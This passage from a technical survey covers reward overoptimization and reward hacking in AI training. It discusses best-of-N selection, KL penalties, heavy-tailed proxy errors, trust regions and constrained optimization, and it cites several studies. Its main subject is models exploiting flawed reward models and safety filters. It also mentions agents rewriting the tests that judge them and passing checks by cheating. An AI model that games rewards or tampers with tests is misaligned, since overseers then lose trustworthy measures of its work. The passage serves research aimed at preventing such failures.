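which approach the exponential rule as α falls to 1 and become linear at α = 2. In this example, α = 1.5 gives a factor of 2.9.

The program sets α separately for each prompt. It uses roughly the top √*N* scores to estimate how densely answers cluster near the maximum score. If many answers score near the maximum, the program moves α towards 2, because aggressive selection would gain little and could exploit errors in the score. If high scores are rare, it moves α towards 1 so that it can pick out the few best answers.

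Hsu and colleagues tested this on maths, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with *N* up to 1,024. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N often improved and then declined, while pessimism stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher true rewards than pessimism without the later decline. But its estimate is noisy below about 50 samples, and because it uses only the proxy scores, it measures how they are distributed and not whether the highest ones are correct.

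Another approach, from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), is to adjust the base model's temperature and combine several reward models, with weights tuned to reduce reward hacking on maths and questions about images.

### Selecting from what a safety filter passes

Many systems run a safety filter first and then return the highest-scoring output that passes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this can fail. The filter lets a few unsafe outputs through, and the selection step tends to pick them if the reward model scores them highly. If 1% of the base model's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output, best-of-N returns one of them 63% of the time at *N* = 100 and 99% at *N* = 500.

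Picking the best of more samples can favor unsafe outputs even if they don't score higher on average. In a simulation, 39% of outputs were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The safe outputs had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe ones. The share of chosen outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192.

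The effect was much smaller with a real language model. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked the rest with a reward model called Beaver. A separate classifier judged 9.1% of the chosen answers unsafe at *N* = 1 and 13.4% at *N* = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, and everything else unchanged, the share fell instead, to 6.8%. More sampling can therefore make a filtered system safer or less safe, depending on how the reward model ranks the unsafe answers that get through the filter.

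A chi-squared penalty limits the damage at any *N*, but it can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has passed. In the simulation, 2.5% of the passing outputs were unsafe, and limiting the chi-squared divergence from the passing outputs to 1 would keep the share of unsafe choices below about 18%. The penalty can also reduce the benefit of a helpful reward model. With Skywork, the penalized method chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection.

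### Robot actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests selection on a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions while avoiding obstacles and human hands. The controller proposes up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator, called the *verifier*, predicts the outcome of each and scores its safety and progress. The researchers deliberately made the verifier inaccurate. In some runs its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands, and in others its predicted object positions had random errors of about 10 cm.

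Each row of the table summarizes 600 episodes across 60 tasks. *Hard* selection always takes the sample with the top score, and *soft* selection is soft best-of-N.

| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Hard, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Hard, simulated arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Soft, simulated arm too weak | 53.0% | 5.2% |
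| Hard, simulated arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Soft, simulated arm too strong | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Hard, position errors | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Soft, position errors | 45.8% | 8.2% |

Even with a faulty verifier, hard selection did slightly better overall than no selection, but it did harm in particular tasks. In the hardest tasks near people, when the simulated arm was too strong, raising *N* from 30 to 75 increased violations from 10% to 18%. Soft selection had fewer violations than hard selection with all three kinds of error, but the table shows a different softness setting for each kind, picked from four after the fact. With 600 episodes per row, some of the improvement could be due to chance.

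Filtering out actions that the verifier predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem. With position errors, applying such a filter to the same saved decisions still led to 95 choices that were actually unsafe at *N* = 5 and 161 at *N* = 75. Retuning the balance between safety and progress helped in some tasks, but made results worse overall when the simulated arm was too weak.

The cap is also much weaker here than in text selection. The controller chooses again every five control steps, so the cap of 75 can compound over up to 40 choices in an episode.

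### What sampling cannot find

Best-of-N can return a good output only if it draws one. To have a 90% chance of drawing at least one correct answer, it needs about 45 draws if the base model is right 5% of the time, about 2,300 if it is right once in a thousand, and about 2.3 million if it is right once in a million. Sriraman and Block prove that it can take on the order of *M* draws to match a policy that makes some outputs *M* times more likely than the base model does, even when the reward model makes no mistakes.

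One way around this is to train the base model on outputs that best-of-N selected, so that good answers become more common before the next round of sampling. But the cap is then relative to the new base model. If a model imitated best-of-100 perfectly, applying best-of-100 to it could make an output up to 10,000 times as likely as it was under the original base model.

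## Penalising distance from a base model during training

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and repeats its search for every question. Training can instead build the preference for high scores into the model itself. The usual method for language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. The result is the base model, *p*.
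2. They sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer is better, and train a reward model on these comparisons. A gap of 2 points between two scores means that the reward model expects people to prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time.
3. They train a copy of the base model, π, to maximize its average score minus β times its KL divergence from *p*.

The third stage subtracts β × ln(π(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) from the score of each sampled answer *x*. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the base model loses 2.3β points.

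### The best policy under the penalty

The ideal result of this training has an exact formula. Write *r*(*x*) for the score of answer *x*, and define

π\*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × e<sup>*r*(*x*)/β</sup> / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = β ln *Z* + β ln(π\*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)). Substituting this into the penalized score cancels *p*(*x*), and the average over π becomes

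β ln *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each base probability by e<sup>*r*(*x*)/β</sup> and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayesian updating. The base model is the prior, the factor e<sup>*r*(*x*)/β</sup> is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. On this view the penalty is useful even if the score is perfect, because without it the best policy writes the highest-scoring answer every time. The Bayesian reading also separates two ways to fail, choosing a bad target distribution and failing to train the model to match it. Korbak and colleagues admit that this reading gives little guidance on how to set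 β.

The analogy also shows a danger in the formula. A careful Bayesian discounts evidence from an unreliable source, but the formula treats every score as reliable. With β = 5, a score of 100 counts as evidence 485 million times stronger than a score of zero, even if the score is wrong.

### Why the running example fails so suddenly

The table applies the formula to the three plans in the running example.

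| β | Chance of the good plan | Chance of the exploit | KL from the base | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.9% | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 11.7% | 1.9% | 0.17 nats | 3.13 | −17.9 |
| 5 | 0.04% | 99.7% | 13.8 nats | 99.7 | −997 |

The change is abrupt because β is in an exponent. Under the base model, the odds of the exploit against the ordinary plan are about 1 in 900,000, and the formula multiplies them by e<sup>99/β</sup>. Halving β squares this multiplier, which is 141 at β = 20, about 20,000 at β = 10 and about 400 million at β = 5. The exploit becomes more likely than the ordinary plan when β falls to about 7.15.

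No value of β raises the expected true value above about 1.201, barely more than the 1.199 of plain imitation. The good plan becomes more likely than the ordinary one only when β is below 0.91, and at those values the exploit is practically certain. The 0.1-quantilizer reached 2.99 on the same plans because it uses only the ranking of the scores, while the penalty method's result also depends on their size.

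Capping the scores would help. If every score above 3 counted as 3, the exploit could never be more than about 1/100,000 as likely as the good plan, and β = 0.5 would give an expected true value of 2.7. In general, if scores lie between 0 and *R*, no answer can become more than e<sup>*R*/β</sup> times as likely as it was under the base model, so the penalty implies a ratio cap.

### Measured overoptimization

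Reward models often fail more gradually than this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the decline with GPT-3 models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much. They called it the *gold* model and used its judgements to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

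With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-N: *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d* × (*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The constant *a* describes the early gain, and *b* describes how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh it. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-N curve using data up to *N* = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to *N* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

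Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model, measured in KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same change in gold score, so a given KL distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the base model but didn't measurably raise the gold score. Its effect was much like stopping training early. According to the paper, this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

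Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's comparisons, using the formula for π\* to turn the trained model's own probabilities into implied scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still overoptimize, and that the reinforcement learning curve also fits them, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

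Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the available data justifies moving from the base. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, people make *M* comparisons, and a fraction *f* of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With a budget of *K* nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

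σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*fM*)}).

A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and 8 nats allows at most 4. Using the whole 8 nats requires *fM* of about 1,500. At that value, a budget above 8 nats can't raise the limit on the true gain, but it leaves more room to exploit errors. Each tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The reward rose roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Over that range, √(ln *M*) grows by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted almost equally well. They selected or reweighted samples from the base model instead of training a policy, so the test provides little evidence about problems that arise during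 training. The assumption of normally distributed rewards also excludes rare disasters like the exploit.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write summaries using Dr.GRPO, a standard algorithm, with a penalty weight of β = 0.01. Even with this penalty, the model drifted far from the base. The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. As the model drifted, the proxy's accuracy at judging its answers dropped towards 50%, no better than guessing. When the penalty weight was reduced to β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed.

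On a separate test of following general instructions, training with the same algorithm reduced how often a model's answers beat human-written references from 37.8% to 26.9%. Ono and colleagues' method, which weakens the updates that a small change in the reward model could reverse, raised the figure to 48.6%. On the summaries, it reached 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. They chose every method's settings using the gold model, which developers can't do when the true reward is unknown. Their method also collapsed at β = 0.001, so it supplements the KL penalty rather than replacing it.

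### When rare errors are very large

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that whether a KL penalty can work depends on the size of the proxy's rare errors. They write the proxy score as the true value plus an error. A score is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding *t* falls more slowly than every decaying exponential function of *t*, as 1/*t*³ does, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

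If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base, some policy has an average score as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. The proof constructs one:

1. Pick a very high threshold *t*.
2. Raise the total probability of all outputs that score above *t* to *c*/*t*, and scale the rest down slightly.
3. The average score rises by roughly *c* or more, because these outputs all score more than *t*.
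4. The KL cost is about (*c*/*t*) × ln((*c*/*t*) / *P*), where *P* is the base's chance of scoring above *t*.

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as *t* rises. The table shows this for *c* = 10.

| Threshold *t* | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost if *P* = 1/*t*³ | KL cost if *P* = e<sup>−*t*</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
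| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

In the lower row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the base model 99.999% of the time. If the true value is light-tailed, its average can hardly rise, so nearly all of the apparent gain is error. The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training would more likely let both the score and the divergence grow large.

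The result is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its average under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The same difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors appears, under slightly stronger conditions, when an agent accepts only outputs that score above a rising threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value of the accepted outputs falls back to the base model's average. A quantilizer behaves the same way as *q* shrinks, so the problem isn't specific to KL divergence.

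Kwa and colleagues then examined two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with the models, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2. Most of the scores were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

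They also searched directly for strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340 nats. Using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02, so a policy can't use this string to exploit the reward model while staying close to Llama. But 16,000 samples are too few to learn much about outputs that occur once in a million tries, and a stronger search might find strings that are easier to exploit.

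Independence is less likely to hold than light tails. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of true value, overoptimization shouldn't occur, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true value, though OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. The highest scores then go mostly to overrated mediocre answers, so selecting strongly for high scores doesn't improve quality, even though the tails are light.

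A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can create a new error. If a trading program gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, training won't teach it to avoid ruin any more than a large loss.

### Penalizing the states visited

All these results treat an answer as a single choice. As the insulin example showed, a penalty on actions can fail when each action changes the situation. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy visits each combination of state and action. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars help manage motorway traffic, and the proxy is average speed. The trained cars blocked the entry ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so a penalty on unfamiliar states discourages it.

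They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ over the states and actions the base policy visits. With χ² as the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

Each gain is relative to the base, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is certain to beat the base. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty that depends only on action probabilities can give such a guarantee.

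In the running example, ρ is about 0.37. For the 0.1-quantilizer, the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.55 in true value over imitation, and the actual improvement is 1.79. But a sample of 10,000 base plans would almost certainly not include the exploit. The estimate of ρ would then be 1, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in each simulation, using the best penalty strength for each method.

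| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The occupancy penalties did better in every row, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using the true reward. For a chatbot that gives one reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because its reply can't affect which prompt it receives. They differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools. Occupancy is also much harder to measure than action probabilities, so the method has to train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and then estimate the occupancy ratios from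 its output.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it, and the worst case affects only the unrelated part. This gives a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

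For the quantilizer in the running example, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.55 to 0.75. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the new method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, though worst-case reward is also what it optimizes. Part of the gain in robustness came simply from training the second network longer. The original method had trained it too little, so it missed some visits to states that the base never reached, and the extra training greatly reduced those visits. Choosing ρ remains a problem. Liu and colleagues tried several values and settled on ones from 0.3 to 0.9 in different simulations.

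### Recipes that drop the penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty towards the base model. An influential one is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, which trains a model to solve competition maths problems. It modifies *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. *DAPO* removes GRPO's KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction isn't necessary.

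That explains why the penalty would get in the way, but it doesn't show that drift is harmless. The choice of reward is a better defence of omitting the penalty. Because reward models are prone to reward hacking, *DAPO* instead gives 1 point if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise, and deducts more for excessive length. A reward with such a narrow range can't have the enormous errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

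The system scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The paper lists the gains from five other changes, which together account for the whole difference, but gives no separate result for removing the penalty. The result shows that training can work without the penalty, but not how the penalty would have affected accuracy or cheating.

*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses *DAPO*'s objective, without the penalty, as its default. Researchers who optimize a learned reward model, as Ono and colleagues do, still tend to keep a penalty. Whether published work uses one thus depends roughly on the kind of reward, though leading developers reveal few details of how they train their own models. *DAPO* still limits how far each update moves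 the model from its own recent version, but these updates can add up to any distance from the base model.

Checking answers automatically can also reward the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with an invented justification, and that agents with access to a computer may rewrite the tests that judge them. Suppose a base model solves a programming task honestly 5% of the time and passes the tests by cheating 0.1% of the time. With a very small KL penalty, the best policy always passes but keeps the base model's ratio of honest to cheating solutions, so about 2% of its answers cheat. Without a penalty, a policy that always passes by cheating scores as well as one that always solves the task honestly.

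Few studies have measured this difference directly. Ono and colleagues varied the penalty only with learned reward models. Gray Swan's tracker shows that current agents still cheat, but it compares finished products that differ in their data, rewards and safety training, so it can't isolate the effect of a KL penalty.

### Does training stay within the base model's reach?

Even without a penalty, the base model may limit what training can find. A language model gives every permitted text a nonzero probability, so the practical question is whether training produces solutions that the base model would almost never generate.

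*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on checkable rewards, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was correct. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when *k* was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) supports this view, finding that the base model's rare correct solutions lost in training usually outnumbered the new ones gained.

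This pattern can occur even when training greatly improves the model in practice. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts, and training makes it solve 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model about 5. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves practically all 100 and the trained model still solves 60. A model can also succeed by luck when *k* is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

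Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reached a different conclusion after training a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it made. Training kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a more recent copy of the trained model, so the penalty never tied it permanently to the original base. Both findings can be right, because a long run can reach an unlikely solution through a series of steps that are each fairly likely at the time, much as the effects of repeated rounds of best-of-N compound.

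*DAPO*'s procedure shows why the starting model matters so much. It samples 16 answers to each question and discards the question if all of them are wrong, because it then has no basis for reinforcing one over another. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a group of 16 has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of containing a correct answer. But each batch contains 8,192 answers, so a trick that passes the check on any question and appears once in a million answers would turn up about once in 122 batches. If it is the only answer in its group to pass, the algorithm gives it almost four times the weight of a passing answer in a group where half pass.

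## Trust regions: staying close to the previous policy

*DAPO*'s limit on the size of each update is an example of a *trust region*. Trust regions are older than language models and address a different problem from the penalty that *DAPO* drops. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually gathers data with its current policy, uses the data to improve that policy, and repeats. A robot that has only walked has almost no data about running, so its evidence that leaning forward helps is reliable only for small changes in how far it leans. Trust regions guard against the wrong value estimates that larger changes can produce. The previous policy serves as the base because it produced the data, whether or not its behaviour is good.

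### A lower bound on improvement

The *advantage* of an action is the extra reward an agent can expect if it takes that action once and then returns to its current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. An obvious way to improve is to switch to the action with the highest estimated advantage in every state. But the estimates contain errors, and a policy that switches everywhere at once can end up worse than the old one. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed *conservative policy iteration*, which moves only part of the way:

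π<sub>new</sub> = (1 − α) × π<sub>old</sub> + α × π′

Here π′ is the policy that takes the actions that appear better, and α is a small mixing weight. The paper proves that a small enough α improves performance if π′ has a positive average advantage over the states the old policy visits, even if π′ chooses badly in some of them. The safe steps can be tiny. Suppose each reward counts 0.99 times as much as one received a step earlier, average reward lies between 0 and 1, and π′ has an average advantage of 0.1 on that scale. The paper's formula then gives α = 0.00025, so the agent follows π′ on one decision in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

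Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any new policy. Their method is usually known as TRPO, and its bound is

*J*(π<sub>new</sub>) ≥ *L*(π<sub>new</sub>) − [4γε / (1 − γ)²] × α².

The terms are:

- *J* is the policy's true expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.
- *L* is an estimate of *J* from the old policy's data. It uses the new policy's actions but assumes that the agent still visits each state as often as before.
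- γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the example above.
- ε is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state.
- α is now the largest total variation between the two policies in any state.

The penalty contains α² because *L* correctly accounts for the first time the new policy disagrees with the old one. *L* is inaccurate only when the two policies disagree at least twice in the same run, and for small α the probability of that is roughly proportional to α².

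With γ = 0.99, the constant in brackets is 4ε × 0.99 / 0.01², or 39,600ε. The estimated gain can't exceed 200αε, because the new policy can gain at most 2αε at each step and the discounted steps add up to 100. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.005, meaning the new policy moves no more than about half a percentage point of probability in any state.

The bound also holds if α² is replaced by the largest KL divergence in any state. By the same reasoning, it can guarantee an improvement only if that divergence is below about 0.000013 nats. TRPO's experiments allowed 0.01 nats, almost 800 times as much, and limited only the average over visited states. Schulman and colleagues explain that the theoretical penalty would make the steps too small to be practical, and that a good fixed penalty is hard to choose. The limit is in effect a tuned step size, which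 the theorem motivates but doesn't guarantee will improve the policy. In practice, TRPO still learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards.

The direction of the KL divergence matters less here than it did for rare harms. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds in either direction, because the proof uses KL only to bound total variation.

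### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO needs expensive calculations at each update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its limit with a simpler rule. Their algorithm, PPO, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy, π<sub>old</sub>, and estimate the advantage *A* of each action it took.
2. For each of those actions, compute the ratio *r* of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under π<sub>old</sub>. At first every ratio is 1.
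3. Compute *r* × *A*, and compute it again with *r* clipped to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Keep the smaller result.
4. Adjust the network to raise the average of these results, going over the same data several times.
5. Make the trained policy the new π<sub>old</sub>.

The table shows the calculation for one action.

| *A* | *r* | *r* × *A* | With *r* clipped | Smaller result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
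| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no reward for raising the probability further |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | pushes the probability back up |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no reward for lowering the probability further |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | pushes the probability back down |

On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping averaged 0.82. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39.

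Clipping removes the incentive to move past the limit but doesn't prevent the policy from doing so. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that every ratio starts at 1, so the first step is the same as without clipping and can go well past the limit. Once an action's ratio is past the limit, its own term doesn't pull it back, and updates for other actions can push it further because one network computes all the probabilities. When they trained a simulated humanoid, PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small only in runs with well-tuned settings.

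Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping from PPO and retuned the other settings. This version scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on three robot tasks, compared with 3,292, 2,513 and 806 for standard PPO. The very poor score without clipping in the original PPO paper came largely from one task. Engstrom and colleagues also show that details such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate can account for much of PPO's success.

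### Language models and mismatched engines

Clipping works less well for language models because their vocabularies are so large. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although it moves only about 0.1% of the probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but the ratio is 0.81, which is within the clipping range. Their method, DPPO, instead estimates the total variation or KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one. Once the estimate passes a threshold, DPPO blocks updates that would move the policy further away. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability.

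Most systems generate text with one program, the *inference engine*, and compute updates with another, the *training engine*. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that the two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because they carry out the arithmetic differently. Data meant to come from the current policy therefore comes from a slightly different one. Delay widens the gap when the model is updated while answers are still being generated. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the part of the gap due to delay grows with the size of the updates, while the part due to arithmetic stays roughly constant.

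Qi and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a small model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so stable training should reach 100%. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed despite very low learning rates. So did methods that measured distance from probabilities recomputed by the training engine instead of those used to generate the text. Most of the damage came from at most 0.5% of updates, which sharply lowered the probability of likely tokens in poorly rated answers. Blocking only the updates that had cut a token's probability by 0.5 or more kept training stable, but a threshold of 0.8 didn't.

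DPPO's rule helps stability, but a limit on total variation still lets a rare action become common in a single round, which a ratio limit is meant to prevent. DPPO also raised scores from a learned reward model faster and further than GRPO did, but higher scores help only to the extent that the reward model is accurate.

Other researchers have kept clipping but changed the limits. *BandPO* (2026) derives a separate clipping range for each token from a divergence limit, which gives rare tokens wider ranges. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) replaces the ratio test with an approximation to a KL limit that takes little compute.

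Developers can also reduce the mismatch itself. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several remedies, including reweighting the data and using the same numerical precision in both engines. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run that used one engine and one set of weights for both jobs. Small numerical differences remained. The delay also remained, because an answer could begin under one version of the model and finish under a later one.

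Long answers weaken the theory further. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider a 4,096-token answer with a reward between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at every token. The classical bound allows the estimated improvement to be wrong by up to 1,677. Their best bound, with further assumptions about the whole answer, reduces this to 4.1, which is still more than the largest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing in this case.

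Their method discards a whole answer if the divergence at any token is too large. In tests on competition maths, it kept training stable where PPO's clipping made the mismatch worse. However, the guarantee requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach, not just in the answers that pass, so it applies only when there is nothing to discard. Discarding answers is therefore useful mainly for removing noisy data and for warning developers when many answers fail the test. Long answers are discarded more often because they have more tokens that could fail.

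### Small steps and unlimited drift

A trust region limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous one, but it doesn't limit the total distance from the original policy over many updates.

Suppose a robot's policy draws a motor setting from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and each of 1,000 updates shifts the average setting by 0.01 nats of KL divergence, or about 0.14 standard deviations. It is tempting to conclude that the final policy is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 nats from the first. But KL divergence doesn't simply add up, and in this case it grows with the square of the distance:

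| Direction of the updates | Distance from the original policy |
|---|---|
| Alternating back and forth | 0 nats |
| Random | 10 nats on average |
| Always the same | 10,000 nats |

The last row is the most worrying because optimization tends to push in a consistent direction. Rare actions can also become common quickly. If each update uses its full 0.01 nats to raise the probability of one action, that action can go from one in a million to more than 99% in about two dozen updates. A limit of 0.01 nats from the *original* policy would keep it below about 0.16%, however many updates were made. Ratio limits also compound. Even if PPO kept every ratio below 1.2, 76 updates would be enough to make a one-in-a-million action certain.

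The guarantee of improvement doesn't help if the reward is wrong, because *J* measures the reward used in training. In the running example, every update could increase *J*, as guaranteed, and the agent could still end up choosing the exploit every time.

Only a fixed anchor limits the total drift. Language model training often uses both clipping, to keep each update reliable, and a KL penalty, to keep the model near its original version. Some recipes, such as *DAPO*, use only clipping, and *ProRL* periodically resets its anchor to the trained model. In the robot example, ten phases that each move the policy 1 nat from that phase's anchor could leave it 100 nats from the original. If the model has learned to exploit the reward before a reset, the penalty then discourages it from returning to its earlier behavior.

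### Adding an explicit safety cost

Another option is to limit a measure of harm directly. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) give the agent a separate *cost* for unsafe behaviour, such as 1 for each step in a dangerous area, and require the expected total cost to stay below a limit *d*. Each update maximizes the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost below *d* and the average KL divergence from the previous policy below δ. The trust region is meant to keep both estimates reliable.

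If the algorithm solves this problem exactly, the new policy's expected cost is at most

*d* + √(2δ) × γ × ε<sub>*C*</sub> / (1 − γ)²,

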